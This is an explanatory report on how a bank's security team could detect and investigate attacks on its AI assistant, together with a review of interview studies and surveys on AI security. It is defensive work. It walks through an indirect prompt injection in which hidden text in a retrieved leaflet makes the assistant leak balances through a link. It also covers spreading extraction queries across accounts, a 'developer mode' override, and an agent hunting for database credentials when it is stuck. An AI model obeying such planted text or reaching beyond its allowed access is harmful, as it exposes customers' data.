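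However, a new FAQ page would produce the same pattern. If somebody changes a savings rate from 3.1% to 4.1%, the logs look the same whether the change is fraud, a typo or the bank's new rate. A data engineer can trace the edit, but only the policy department can tell the analyst which rate is correct.

### Malicious model artifacts

A SOC is better equipped to investigate a malicious model file than any other threat on the list, provided that the bank runs the model itself. Code in the file runs with the same access as the program that loads it. The server's logs might show the loading process starting a command shell, reading a credentials file or connecting to an unfamiliar address. An analyst who has investigated other malware will recognise all of these actions.

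Loading a harmless model can also look suspicious. Some libraries download missing files from Hugging Face, and some start a compiler the first time they run, so new processes and outside connections don't prove an attack. To check, a machine learning engineer can load a clean copy of the same model on an isolated machine and compare the logs from both loads.

CoSAI recommends logging the model's name and version to help detect an unauthorised swap. But an attacker could keep the old name, so the server should also record a cryptographic fingerprint of the file it loaded. If the fingerprint differs from that of the approved file, the analyst knows someone has replaced or altered the file. The machine learning engineer can then check whether the change was an unrecorded emergency update.

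### Model extraction

An attacker can copy a model's behaviour by sending it many varied questions and training another model on the answers. The copy may be valuable in itself, or the attacker may use it to test attacks before trying them on the original. In an ATLAS case study that CyberDefenders describes, Microsoft's red team copied an internal model and used the copy to find inputs that the original mishandled.

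A rule that counts requests per account will catch an attacker who collects 100,000 answers from one account in a weekend. If the attacker spreads those requests over 500 accounts and 60 days, each account sends only three or four a day. Lowering the threshold that far would flag customers who are comparing mortgages. Price comparison sites and the bank's own tests also send large, systematic sets of questions.

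A data scientist can judge whether the set of questions covers the subject more evenly than real customers' questions would. The bank's fraud team can look for links between the accounts, such as a shared device or address. Customers have to sign in to use the assistant, and 500 convincing bank accounts are hard to get, so the bank is better protected than a public chatbot. The response times that CoSAI recommends tracking are a weaker clue, because a busy afternoon can change them too. As long as the bank rents its model, the provider has more to lose from extraction than the bank does.

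### Theft of data through outputs

An assistant can disclose anything that enters its context (the text it receives for a request), including the system prompt, internal documents and the results of look-ups. A fine-tuned model may also reproduce details from its training data. In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to learn only whether a particular person's record was in that data.

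The text of the assistant's answers is the most direct evidence. A filter can search it for account numbers, secret keys and sentences from the system prompt. Most of the filter's alerts will probably be false, because customers ask for their own account numbers, and policy documents contain sample ones.

Suppose an answer contains an account number that isn't the customer's. The analyst can narrow down the cause by tracing where the number came from. If the same number appears in the question, the customer typed it. If it appears in a retrieved passage, the policy department may have published a sample or made a mistake. If it appears in the result of a look-up, the access control has failed. If it appears nowhere else in the session, the model may have learned it from training data or invented a number in the right format. The core banking team can check whether the account exists, and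 a privacy specialist can decide whether the bank has to report a breach.

### Stolen credentials used to run models

In this case the attacker bypasses the assistant by finding the bank's key for the model provider, perhaps in a notebook, and using it to send their own requests at the bank's expense. These requests never pass through the hosting application, so its logs look normal.

The provider's records may show the attacker's network address, the model they chose and how much text they sent. Totals alone can reveal calls made outside the application. If the application logged 40,000 model calls on Tuesday and the provider charged for 61,000, about 21,000 came from somewhere else. Retries after a timeout, or a bill that uses a different time zone, can explain smaller gaps.

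The most likely harmless explanation for a large gap is that a data scientist borrowed the production key to run an evaluation. This is easy to check if each person and program has a separate key. Otherwise, the investigation is much like the one for the stolen administrator password, and the platform team can usually interpret the records without knowing much about models. However, a change in spending may be the only warning, and a SOC doesn't normally receive invoices.

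### Misuse of an agent's tools

An attacker can also reach another system through the model by getting it to request an action that the application then carries out. Prompt injection is one way to do this, and broad permissions increase the damage. The bank's assistant can only read account data, so the worst outcome is disclosure of that data. If it could also send emails, an attacker might have it read an account and email the data to an outside address.

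When a model can use several tools, the order of its calls matters as much as the calls themselves. Looking up a customer's account and emailing a customer are both normal, but looking up one customer's account and then emailing a different customer is suspicious. CoSAI's incident framework recommends recording each call's arguments as well as its name and error rate. Without the arguments, an analyst couldn't tell that the two calls involved different people.

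Agents can behave strangely without any attacker. CoSAI gives the example of an agent that closes a curtain because someone said "thanks". An agent might also repeat a failed look-up ten times, which resembles an intruder trying different accounts. The application's developer will know whether the software retries automatically, and the core banking team can describe normal use of the account system to the analyst.

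### An indirect injection on the bank's assistant

The policy department adds a partner insurer's travel insurance leaflet to the retrieval store. Before the leaflet reached the bank, someone had tampered with it by adding a sentence in white letters on a white background. Readers can't see the sentence, but the software extracts it with the rest of the text. The sentence tells an assistant to look up the customer's accounts and put the balances into a web link at the end of its answer.

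The following Tuesday, a customer asks what the travel insurance covers after a missed flight. The answer is in the leaflet and requires no account data. These are the records, all of which carry the same trace number:

| Time | System | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 11:32:07 | Hosting application | Customer 5512 asks about missed flights; the application labels the question "general information" |
| 11:32:07 | Retrieval store | Three passages, including passage 9 from version 3 of the insurer's leaflet |
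| 11:32:08 | Hosting application | Question, passages and version 41 of the system prompt go to the model |
| 11:32:09 | Hosting application | The model's output is a request to look up customer 5512's accounts |
| 11:32:09 | Account system | The assistant's credential reads three balances for customer 5512; access allowed |
| 11:32:12 | Hosting application | The answer covers missed flights and ends with a link to an unfamiliar website, with the balances in the address |

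The SOC has a rule that raises an alert when a look-up follows a question labeled "general information". The rule is far from perfect, because the application sometimes mislabels questions about balances. In this case the access control worked, since the account system released only the customer's own data. The account system's log therefore shows nothing unusual, and the look-up looks suspicious only when an analyst reads it together with the question.

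The analyst first checks whether the customer asked for a balance earlier in the session and finds no such request. The analyst then reads the three passages and finds the hidden sentence. The application's developer confirms that the system prompt doesn't call for look-ups on insurance questions, and the policy department confirms that it never wrote the sentence. The analyst now knows that this was an attack and how it worked.

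It is unknown whether the customer opened the link. If they did, the browser sent the balances straight to the attacker's website, so the bank may have no record of the click. The safe assumption is that the attacker has the balances.

Before anyone deletes the leaflet, the bank should copy the retrieval store, because CoSAI's incident framework advises preserving evidence before containment. The analyst can then search for every conversation that used passage 9. Suppose there were 214 since Friday, of which 38 led to a look-up, and 31 of those ended with the link. The bank should contact those 31 customers and check the other seven look-ups.

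### What missing records would cost

If the bank hadn't recorded the customer's question, the analyst would see a customer's balances being read during that customer's own session. That happens thousands of times a day, so a tier 1 analyst would probably close the alert. The bank might still have kept the label "general information", but the analyst couldn't check whether it was right without the question.

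Without the retrieved text, the analyst would know that the look-up was unnecessary but not what caused it. The customer might come under suspicion, or the data science team might blame the model's randomness. Recording only the document's title would help until somebody edited the document, after which the title would lead to a clean version. Recording a document version number and a passage number avoids this problem, as long as the bank keeps old versions. Without the retrieved text, the bank would also struggle to find the other 213 conversations. It could search the answers for the same link, but a more careful attacker would vary the link.

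If the application hadn't logged its tool calls, the analyst would have to rely on the account system's log. The trace number in that log would still connect the read of customer 5512's balances to the conversation, but the analyst couldn't tell whether the model had requested the look-up or the application had run it automatically. If the account system recorded only the credential and the time, the analyst would have to guess which of many simultaneous conversations a read belonged to. The answer containing a link with the balances in it would still be strong evidence, but many misused look-ups leave nothing visible in the answer.

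Rerunning the question may not recover the missing evidence, because the model might answer the insurance question without touching the accounts. CoSAI therefore advises keeping the model's original output.

Cost is a fairly weak reason for not keeping these records, since 100,000 model calls a day, at about ten kilobytes of text each, produce only one gigabyte. Privacy is a stronger reason, because full conversation logs create a second store of customers' financial details that an attacker could steal. CoSAI recommends privacy controls for these logs. The bank could send the SIEM only the trace numbers, labels, document versions and tool calls, and keep the conversations in a restricted store for a limited time. An attack that the SOC discovers after that time will be harder to reconstruct.

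The hidden sentence also remains in the logs, so if the SOC uses a language model to summarise the case, the sentence enters that model's context too. CoSAI's incident framework suggests running such tools in isolated environments.

### Threats with little or no trace at run time

A backdoor in the weights leaves no evidence until its trigger appears. Even then, the log contains an ordinary question and a wrong answer that looks like any other mistake. The best evidence may be months old, in the history of a dataset or the record of who supplied the model, and the bank probably has neither if the provider trained the model.

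Slow extraction leaves records, but each one looks normal, and the attacker trains the copy elsewhere. An attacker who has a copy of the weights can test thousands of injections in private and send the bank only the one that works, so the bank's logs never show the failed attempts. Membership inference can also consist of a few ordinary questions.

A malicious artifact usually leaves some trace, but perhaps not on a system the SOC monitors. Its code may run within seconds of the file loading, and a data scientist may first load the file on a laptop or a rented experimental server whose logs don't reach the SIEM. A SOC that monitors only the production server would miss that activity.

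To close these gaps, the SOC needs access to older records, such as dataset versions, document edits, scan results and model signatures, rather than more prompt logs. The data science team has to keep these records long enough to be useful. Some evidence will come from outside the logs. If the assistant gave out the false fraud-line number, the first sign would probably be a customer complaint to the call centre, so staff there need to know that a wrong answer from the assistant can be a security matter.

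## Interviews with data scientists and security analysts

An investigation like the one into the insurance leaflet works only if the data science team keeps the right records and the SOC knows whom to ask about them. Three interview studies from 2020 to 2023 found that security staff and data scientists were mostly unprepared for attacks on models. Most models at the time made predictions, such as sales forecasts or image labels, so the findings are now partly out of date. Newer interview studies cover generative AI, but each examines only one side of the problem.

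### How organisations secured their models in 2020

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed people at 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020). The interviews were about adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that exploit how a model learns or responds, such as data poisoning and model extraction. At each organisation, the researchers spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure. In some cases these two worked in the same team or were the same person.

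Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, and ten worked in cybersecurity. All the organisations were familiar with the Security Development Lifecycle, a Microsoft process that adds security checks to each stage of building software. A general lack of security experience therefore can't easily explain the answers.

| Do you secure your machine learning systems today? | Organisations |
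|---|---|
| Yes | 3 |
| No | 22 |
| No satisfactory answer (all government bodies) | 3 |

Of the 25 organisations that answered, 22 did not secure their models. The paper's introduction instead counts 25 of 28 organisations without the right tools. Kumar and colleagues don't explain the difference, but they may have added the three government bodies to the 22. The share hardly changes (88% or 89%). The difference in wording matters more, because an organisation can protect its model server with ordinary passwords and firewalls and still lack tools for spotting poisoned data.

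All 28 organisations considered the security of their AI systems important, but only five had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning and only six were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst named targeted phishing and malware as the main threats and said that attacks on models looked "futuristic", a ranking that may have been sensible in 2020.

Ten organisations said data poisoning was the attack that would hurt them most, six said model stealing, four said model inversion and four said a backdoored model. None chose a supply chain attack, but each could pick only one threat, so some may still have worried about it. The full counts by answer and by sector each add up to 29, which doesn't match the number of organisations, so at least one figure in each list is probably wrong.

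Many security analysts also assumed that popular machine learning libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch had already passed tests against these attacks. Kumar and colleagues think this assumption came from experience with ordinary software, which large companies usually test before publishing. One respondent whose organisation rented its machine learning from a cloud service expected the provider to supply robust models.

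The sample left out start-ups, came mostly from the United States and Europe, and included many organisations in security-sensitive fields. Kumar and colleagues give little detail on how they chose the organisations or analysed the answers, which makes the study hard to repeat.

### What incident responders needed

Kumar and colleagues then compared what security teams had for ordinary software with what they had for models, and wrote a list of requests to researchers based on the gaps. They didn't count how many interviewees wanted each item. The list is an agenda that experienced security engineers wrote after listening to the interviewees.

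The interviewees wanted logs that developers could export to a SIEM. An operating system already records events such as the start of a new process, but a model's developers would first need to decide which activities have a high impact. They would then run the attacks they feared most against their own system and check that each attack left events an analyst could trace back to it. For example, the bank's data science team could hide an instruction in a test document and check that the SIEM shows both the instruction and the look-up it causes.

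Interviewees also asked for detection rules that analysts could share. For ordinary systems, analysts can write rules in Sigma, a common format, so one analyst's discovery can protect many organisations. But a common format may not be enough for generative applications. The bank's rule about look-ups after a "general information" question would be useless to another bank whose application doesn't label questions.

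Once analysts confirm an attack, they have to work out how far it has spread, known as its "blast radius". With ransomware, they find the machines connected to the infected one and take them off the network. A model is harder to isolate because other systems depend on its output and may fail unexpectedly if it is removed. Kumar and colleagues suggested research into isolating a compromised model from healthy ones, as antivirus software quarantines an infected file.

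The interviewees had more questions than answers about forensics. An investigator might need the model file, the training data, the queries, the telemetry or even the hardware, but nobody had established which of these mattered for which attack. The collection method would also differ between a model on a phone and one rented from a cloud provider. It was also unclear how an analyst could identify the attacker, since the usual clues include the attacker's infrastructure and tools.

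Repairing a model after an attack was a further problem. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline in 2016 after Twitter users manipulated it into posting offensive messages. A company can't always do that with a model installed on customers' devices. Even if it can replace the model, it needs to know that the new one performs as well and resists the same attack.

Kumar and colleagues also asked for a shared catalogue of attacks on models, which ATLAS now provides. Later tools and guidance have partly met some of their other requests.

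### How practitioners picture an attack

Even with good logs, an analyst and a data scientist can misunderstand each other. In *Industrial practitioners’ mental models of adversarial machine learning*, Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022) studied how 15 people at European companies with fewer than 200 staff thought about attacks. Each participant described a project, drew its pipeline on a digital whiteboard and marked possible threats. The interviewers described specific attacks only after that, and asked how they would work against the participant's project.

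Two researchers separately labelled the themes in the transcripts and drawings. Their agreement was 0.71 for the transcripts and 0.85 for the drawings, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

Participants often drifted from attacks on models into ordinary security. One was discussing evasion, in which an attacker alters an input to make the model get it wrong, and ended up talking about the company's keys. Another believed that membership inference required logging in to the company's computers, although an attacker may only need to query the model. A third took "backdoor" to mean a malicious Python package and drew it that way.

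A misunderstanding like the last one could easily derail an investigation at the bank. If a SOC analyst asks whether the assistant has a backdoor, the data science team might check its software packages but not its training data, find nothing and say no.

However, the participants treated the two kinds of security differently. Thirteen of the 15 mentioned a defence, and all 13 named an ordinary one such as encryption or passwords. Eight also mentioned measures that make attacks on models harder, such as having people check the data or retraining the model, but they often used these for other reasons. An analyst who asks only about security controls may therefore miss useful ones that the data science team considers part of quality control.

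Participants also took attacks on models less seriously. Seven doubted that attackers had the motive or ability to carry them out, and nine thought they already had techniques that worked as defences. But one had seen ordinary criminals commit partly automated fraud by exploiting gaps in AI systems, probably without knowing that the attack had an academic name.

Academic papers on these attacks usually study a single model. Eleven of the 15 participants instead described a sequence of steps, and some placed the model within a larger product. Their view suits generative applications better because an indirect injection involves a document, a model and often a tool. An analyst could ask for a similar drawing of the bank's assistant before any incident.

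Two multinational companies refused to take part after internal risk assessments, so the study provides little evidence about firms large enough to have their own SOC. Nine of the 14 participants who reported their education had a PhD. Bieringer and colleagues say they held the interviews between April and July 2019, but also that they held them remotely because of the COVID-19 pandemic, so the year is probably wrong.

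### From missing incentives to missing defences

Mink, Kaur and colleagues tried to explain why defences were missing in *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy* (2023). They recruited 21 data scientists, data engineers and people in similar jobs through the freelancing website Upwork, and paid each $89 for a 90-minute interview. All had spent at least a year developing models or gathering data for them in a company. Most of their projects were predictive, such as forecasting sales or classifying images, though a few involved summarising documents or transcribing speech.

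The recruitment notice did not mention security, and the interviewers waited to see whether participants would raise it themselves. This was a good precaution, because people who volunteer for a security study are likely to know more about the subject than their colleagues.

Nearly half of the participants had not heard of adversarial machine learning, and only one had ever implemented a defence against it. None monitored a model for adversarial attacks. Some tracked accuracy or compared recent data with older data, which might reveal heavy poisoning. Others relied on clients to report errors, and several did not monitor their models at all.

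Responsibility was usually undefined. Only one participant reported having a dedicated team for attacks on models. Some others protected data out of a personal sense of duty, and several did only what their job explicitly required.

The teams were also isolated from each other. One participant, a data scientist and manager in banking, had never worked on a project with the company's information security team and said "we live in two different sets of worlds". Yet the participant relied on that team as the first line of defence. The bank's clients could query its models, so a dishonest client might extract information without breaking into anything the security team monitored.

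Data scientists often didn't know how colleagues had collected or cleaned the data, and data engineers didn't always know how the models would use it. This is a particular problem with data poisoning, because a team that works at only one end of the pipeline may not connect altered data with its later effects.

Mink and colleagues link these findings in a causal chain, which runs roughly as follows:

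1. Practitioners mostly learn what their projects, compliance courses and degrees require.
2. The clients and managers who set project requirements rarely know about attacks on models, so they don't ask for defences. Courses seldom cover the subject either.
3. Practitioners therefore come across it by chance, perhaps in a podcast or a difficult academic paper, and may misunderstand it.
4. As a result, they don't test or monitor their models for these attacks, and their managers have little information about the risk.
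5. Any defence then has to compete for time and money with work that clients have asked for. With nobody responsible for it, it usually loses.

The chain could also be self-reinforcing, because a company that doesn't look for attacks will find few and so have little reason to start looking.

One exception supports this account. A data scientist who worked on military intelligence faced frequent attempts to deceive the team's models, had colleagues who specialised in machine learning security, and had to consider attacks as part of the job. Even there, clients seldom asked for protection, so the team had to insist on it. This suggests that attacks themselves can create a strong incentive, although a single case isn't enough to separate their effect from that of a military budget.

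Companies may lack defences simply because attacks on models are rare, which Bieringer and colleagues consider possible. Mink and colleagues reply that several real attacks are on record and that companies probably miss others because they are hard to detect. The interviews can't show whether attacks are rare, but a company that has never monitored its models can't treat the absence of alerts as evidence that it is safe.

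Better information would not be enough by itself. After the interviewers explained the attacks, some participants wanted to learn more, but others still thought of security as somebody else's field. Some defences also reduce a model's accuracy. One participant said a bank would not accept this because it would lose money, and that the security staff should adapt instead.

Mink and colleagues recommend assigning responsibility explicitly and starting with lightweight monitoring, which needn't affect the model's accuracy. They warn that monitoring queries can create new privacy risks, much as the bank's conversation logs would.

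The participants were Upwork freelancers, who may differ from permanent staff. They were mostly men and aged between 23 and 37. The researchers interviewed no security teams, so their findings about isolation are based only on the participants' accounts.

### SOC staff on language models

For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (August 2026), Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 people working in security operations centres (SOCs) at 17 organisations. They included analysts, security engineers, managers and red teamers, who attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses. The interviews took place between January 2025 and April 2026 and lasted 79 minutes on average.

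The study is about SOCs using large language models for their own work and was not designed to find out whether they monitor the chatbots and agents that other departments build. Its results are useful here mainly for showing what SOC staff know about these models and how they think attackers might exploit them.

Participants listed possible uses for language models, ranked them by impact and feasibility, and drew an ideal workflow. They then had to argue against their own design. The researchers recorded whether each claim came from experience or expectation.

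Most participants liked using the models to write reports and summarise threat information. Far fewer trusted them to detect or analyse incidents. One manager's model kept flagging nightly backups as suspicious, because large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft to anyone who doesn't know about the backups. The bank's weekly attack tests could mislead SOC analysts in the same way.

The researchers gave participants five risks to assess, including invented answers and excessive trust in the model. They left out prompt injection and data poisoning because these are methods of attack rather than consequences, but many participants brought them up anyway. One red teamer had found a badly configured AI assistant that gave access to all employees' salaries. Another asked for "incident response playbooks for LLM attacks", which suggests at least one SOC didn't have them.

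The contrast with the analyst who called such attacks "futuristic" in 2020 is weak evidence of a general change, because Thurner and colleagues accepted only people who already had experience with language models. Most participants also worked in Europe, and many came through the researchers' contacts.

Someone who knows about prompt injection may not be able to investigate it. One security engineer used language models daily but admitted not fully understanding them. A manager said SOCs lack the machine learning expertise to fine-tune a model. Participants also recommended safeguards they didn't use themselves. For example, nearly all mentioned giving a model access to the organisation's own documents to make its answers more accurate, but only one reported doing so.

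SOC staff who adopt a language model face some of the same problems as a data science team. A senior security manager asked whether the analyst, the SOC manager, the head of security or the vendor would be responsible if the model made a mistake. The managers in the study knew how to run a SOC but had not settled this question for a system of their own.

### People who build generative applications and agents

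Recent interviews with people who build AI agents suggest that security still comes after making the product work. The teams interviewed for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) put quality and correctness first and often relied on the system's design for security, such as by making an agent read-only. In a related survey, 69% of agents retrieved confidential data.

The bank's assistant is also read-only, but the insurance leaflet caused it to leak customers' balances. Read-only access reduces the damage that agents handling confidential data can do, but they still need monitoring.

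For *Focused on the User, Overlooking the Risks* (2026), Zhang, Xu and colleagues interviewed 28 independent developers of AI agents in China. They recruited most of them through social media and excluded people who built agents inside companies. The interviews show what builders tend to notice when no employer sets rules for them, but not how a data science team works with a security operations center (SOC), because these developers don't have one.

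The developers worried most about what users would see, such as invented facts or content unsuitable for children. Only one developer brought up prompt injection unasked, and compared it to attacks on databases. Eleven were unaware of risks such as model copying even after the interviewers asked about them. Twenty-one rarely read the formal documentation of outside services before connecting them to their agents.

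Some developers had already seen odd behaviour that a SOC would want to know about. In one case, a viewer typed "developer mode" and told a digital presenter to be a cat and meow 100 times, which it did. Another developer warned that an agent that can't finish its task normally may look for database credentials in local files. An analyst who doesn't know the task could mistake this for an intruder searching for passwords.

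Thirteen developers wrote their own safeguards for their agents, such as code to remove personal details, and rarely used specialised security tools. A company that later adopts one of these agents may therefore get protections that nobody else has tested and logs that don't fit any SIEM.

AI governance professionals at companies made more specific demands in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026). They asked for records of each agent's context, including how it had authenticated and which permissions were active at the time. They wanted to use these to judge the blast radius of a bad decision, as Kumar and colleagues had wanted to in 2020. They also asked for real-time monitoring and a "kill switch".

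A kill switch would stop further leaks from the bank's assistant, but the analyst would still have to trace the conversations that had already used the altered leaflet. The context records would help if they listed the retrieved passages as well as the permissions.

Testers who find a weakness may struggle to get it fixed, and better detection tools won't help much if nobody acts on the findings. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of people who red-team generative AI, attributes part of the problem to resistance and inertia within organisations. These limit which harms the testers identify and often marginalise the testers.

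### What small samples can show

Small interview studies are quite good at finding possible causes. If one practitioner in ten avoided a defence because it reduces accuracy, a random sample of 21 would have an 89% chance of including at least one such person (1 − 0.9²¹). A questionnaire might miss that reason if its designer hadn't thought to list it.

Researchers often stop when further interviews raise no new themes, a point known as saturation. Bieringer and colleagues saw no new topics after eight interviews, and Thurner and colleagues found nothing substantially new between the 19th and the 25th. This suggests that their lists of themes are fairly complete for people like those they interviewed, but it doesn't show how common each theme is.

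A cause becomes more believable when it turns up in different places. In four of the studies, some interviewees expected somebody else to protect the model:

| Study | Interviewees | Whom some of them relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Developers and security staff at 28 organisations | Makers of libraries, cloud providers |
| Bieringer and colleagues | 15 people at small European companies | Clients, other teams |
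| Mink and colleagues | 21 data scientists, engineers and similar staff | Security and IT staff, web developers, the company's owner |
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues | 28 independent developers in China | Platforms, model providers, users |

Unclear responsibility appears in different countries, in companies of different sizes, and with both older and newer kinds of AI. The studies aren't fully independent, because Mink and colleagues built on the two earlier ones and adapted a definition from Bieringer and colleagues. Still, the repeated answers make it unlikely that the problem was limited to one group.

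Samples this small give only rough estimates of how common a practice is. If the 25 organisations in the 2020 study had been a random sample, the true share that didn't secure their models could plausibly have been anywhere from 69% to 97%. Some practitioners may monitor their models for attacks even though none of the 21 interviewed did. If 13% of all practitioners did so, a random sample of 21 would still include none of them about one time in 20.

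None of these samples was random, and a margin of error can't correct for that. Companies with something to hide may refuse to take part, and people who have thought about a subject are more likely to volunteer. Larger surveys with carefully chosen respondents are better for finding out how many organisations have named a monitoring owner.

In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), Kakkad, Chung and colleagues surveyed 12 professionals, a sample small enough to mislead. They modelled part of their work on the 2020 study, but used a ten-minute online survey and recruited participants through a 2023 conference and a university's alumni network. They report that about 95% had worked with machine learning algorithms, which is impossible with 12 people, since 11 would be 92% and 12 would be 100%.

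They also tested six links between a participant's background and concern about attacks, and three were statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold. Testing six links makes it more likely that at least one will appear significant by chance. After a standard correction, which divides the threshold by six, only one link remains significant. The survey may offer ideas for a larger study, but it can't establish that security education makes people more concerned.

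The causal chain that Mink and colleagues propose needs a different kind of test. Researchers could compare companies that have made somebody responsible for attacks on their models with similar companies that haven't, and check which ones monitor for such attacks. Companies that appoint someone may already have bigger budgets or have suffered an attack, so following the same companies before and after the appointment would be better. If monitoring didn't improve, unclear responsibility would probably matter less than the interviewees believed.

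## Surveys of ownership, skills and known breaches

Surveys with hundreds of respondents could show how common the problems that interviewees described are, but many come from companies that sell AI security, and few publish their questions in full.

HiddenLayer (2026), a US company that sells software for protecting AI models, surveyed 250 IT and security leaders. Of these, 73% reported internal conflict over who owns AI security controls, and 31% didn't know whether their organisation had suffered an AI breach in the past 12 months. Its press release doesn't define a breach or explain how HiddenLayer chose its respondents.

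### Which team owns AI security

The level of disagreement seems steady. In the previous edition, 76% of 250 IT leaders reported "ongoing internal debate" about which teams should control AI security (HiddenLayer, 2024; the company apparently misdated the press release by a year). A three-point difference between samples of this size could easily be chance, and a debate is milder than a conflict. Neither word shows how serious the disagreement was, since two managers who argued over whose budget should pay for a model scanner could answer yes, and so could two teams that had each left an alert for the other to handle.

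Three other surveys looked at who is in charge. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025) presents the first. The security firm Acuvity ran the second, and Security Magazine reported its findings on ownership. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) analyses the third, an annual survey by the SANS Institute, which sells security training. Fourteen companies sponsored that survey, including Google, Microsoft and Wiz (SANS Institute, 2026).

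| Survey | Respondents | Who paid | Result on ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenLayer | 250 IT and security leaders | HiddenLayer | 73% report internal conflict |
| Cloud Security Alliance | 300 IT and security professionals | Google, which also helped write the questions | Security teams lead AI protection in 53% of organisations |
| Acuvity | 275 executives at firms with at least 500 staff | Acuvity | Chief information officer leads in 29%, chief data officer in 17%, infrastructure team in 15%, chief information security officer in 14.5% |
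| Bromiley | 536 IT and security staff | 14 technology and security companies | Security team has a role in governing AI in 76% |

The 53% and the 14.5% could both be right. In a company where the security team reports to the chief information officer, one respondent might name the team and another the officer. The difference probably also reflects who was surveyed. The Cloud Security Alliance surveyed IT and security professionals, while Acuvity's sample included chief information officers and chief data officers, who may have named themselves. *Just six percent of CISOs have AI protection in place* (BetaNews, 2025) reports a separate survey in which only 10% of companies had a dedicated AI security team. In the other companies, the work mostly fell to existing IT or security teams.

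A security team with a role in governing AI may do little more than write policy. In Bromiley's breakdown of the work, 30% of respondents report doing security assessments and penetration tests, 26% work with IT and data teams on secure deployment, 19% develop policies and risk frameworks, and 16% monitor for breaches. These shares total 91%, so each respondent may have picked a single main activity. If so, more than 16% of security teams may do some monitoring.

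None of these results shows who has to act on an alert. The bank's head of security could truthfully answer that the security team leads AI protection, because it approved the assistant before launch. But the data science team might hold the only logs, with nobody assigned to read them at 02:14 on a Sunday.

### Executives and the people who do the work

Senior staff tend to give more reassuring answers. In the SANS survey, half of the 57 senior security leaders said they had a formal AI risk management programme, compared with 36% of the practitioners in the main sample, who answered the same question. Bromiley treats this as a real difference in perception. But even with a random sample of 57, the leaders' figure would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, and the two groups may work for different organisations.

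Heimdal, another security company, found a similar pattern among 1,000 IT professionals in 2026. In the United States, 29% of top executives and vice-presidents said their organisation had AI risk under control, compared with 7% of the mid-level practitioners who managed that risk. The gap was smaller in the United Kingdom, where the figures were 18% and 11%. These gaps may arise because executives know about policies that nobody follows, or because practitioners don't know about work in other departments.

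Data scientists are largely missing from these surveys. The chief data officers in Acuvity's survey come closest, but they may know little about which tool calls an application logs. A survey could ask the data science team and the SOC at each organisation separately who acts on an alert, then compare their answers. If each team named the other, nobody would own monitoring, even if both teams were confident that someone did.

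### A shortage of AI users or of defenders

Most surveys count both using AI to sort alerts and investigating attacks on a chatbot as "AI skills", so an employer that lacks "AI skills" may need people for either task.

The largest of these surveys is the ISC2 (2025) workforce study, which surveyed 16,029 cybersecurity practitioners and decision-makers online in May and June 2025. AI was among the top skill needs for 41% of them, ahead of cloud security at 36%. A question about learning separates general AI skills from skills in defending AI a little better. It found that 48% were working on general AI knowledge, while 35% were studying AI systems at risk to understand their vulnerabilities. The 35% figure is the closest of these results to a measure of interest in defending AI, but someone who has started to study attacks on models can't necessarily investigate one.

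Job advertisements are no clearer. SC Media's *AI skills in cybersecurity jobs double, but junior hiring lags* (2026) describes an AI Workforce Consortium study in which 28.5% of cybersecurity advertisements in the G7 countries asked for AI skills, up from 14.2% a year earlier. In a related Cisco survey, 49% of employers struggled to find junior candidates with hands-on experience of AI agents. That experience could mean building an agent to search the SIEM or protecting one that customers use. Jobs with senior titles grew by 65% and junior ones by only 5.9%, although junior analysts are usually the first to review alerts.

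The ISC2 (2026) survey of 856 professionals who already used AI at work mainly covers skill in using AI rather than in securing AI systems. Over the previous year, 65% had spent more time deciding when to trust AI recommendations, and 63% more time checking AI output. An analyst could become very good at checking a chatbot's summary of a phishing alert without ever seeing the records of a retrieval store.

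*2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports answers from 444 respondents. The most common top challenge was a lack of skilled staff, named by 14%. Asked "Is AI/ML a defined part of your SOC operations?", 36% answered yes, and another 43% used such tools outside any defined workflow. These answers concern AI as a tool for the SOC rather than as a system to defend. The survey also found that 45% of respondents at least partly monitored equipment such as smart sensors and factory machines, but the report gives no matching figure for chatbots or other AI applications.

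Data exposure was the top concern for 52% of respondents, against 12% for tampering with a model and 10% for data poisoning. The Cloud Security Alliance takes this as a sign that respondents overlook AI-specific threats, but the evidence is weak because the categories overlap. The altered insurance leaflet at the bank was a poisoned document that caused data exposure, so an expert could reasonably have chosen either category.

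The surveys are therefore evidence of a general shortage of AI skills, but they can't show how much of that shortage is among defenders. A more useful survey question would be whether anyone in the SOC could trace a chatbot's wrong answer to the document that caused it.

### What a reported breach rate can show

HiddenLayer's 2026 press release gives no overall breach rate, and such a figure would mean little when 31% of respondents can't tell whether they have had an AI breach. Suppose that, of 100 organisations, 20 report a breach, 49 report none and 31 don't know. The reported rate would be 20%, but if all 31 had suffered a breach, the true rate would be 51%.

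Leaving out the 31 and dividing 20 by the remaining 69 gives 29%. That is a fair estimate only if organisations that can't tell suffer breaches as often as the others, but they may well have weaker defences. Even with 10,000 randomly chosen respondents, which would bring the margin of error below one percentage point, the true rate could still lie anywhere between 20% and 51%.

Even that range is correct only if everyone who answered yes or no was right. A bank that didn't log tool calls could miss the attack made through the leaflet and answer no in good faith. If ten of the 49 organisations had missed a breach and answered no, the upper limit would rise to 61%.

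Such mistakes are likely, given how SOCs find incidents. In Crowley's survey, alerts from security software on laptops and servers triggered a response at 86% of SOCs, automated SIEM alerts at 78% and reports from users at 77%. The leaflet would not have set off an alert on a laptop or server, because no malicious program ran there. Without a SIEM rule written for the assistant, the bank would have depended on a customer noticing the odd link.

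### Three editions that don't form a trend

In the 2025 edition of HiddenLayer's survey, 74% of organisations said they definitely knew they had had an AI breach. That is hard to reconcile with the result a year later, when 31% didn't know whether they had had one. At most 69% can then have been sure of a breach. Known breaches may have fallen, respondents may have become less certain, or the question may have changed.

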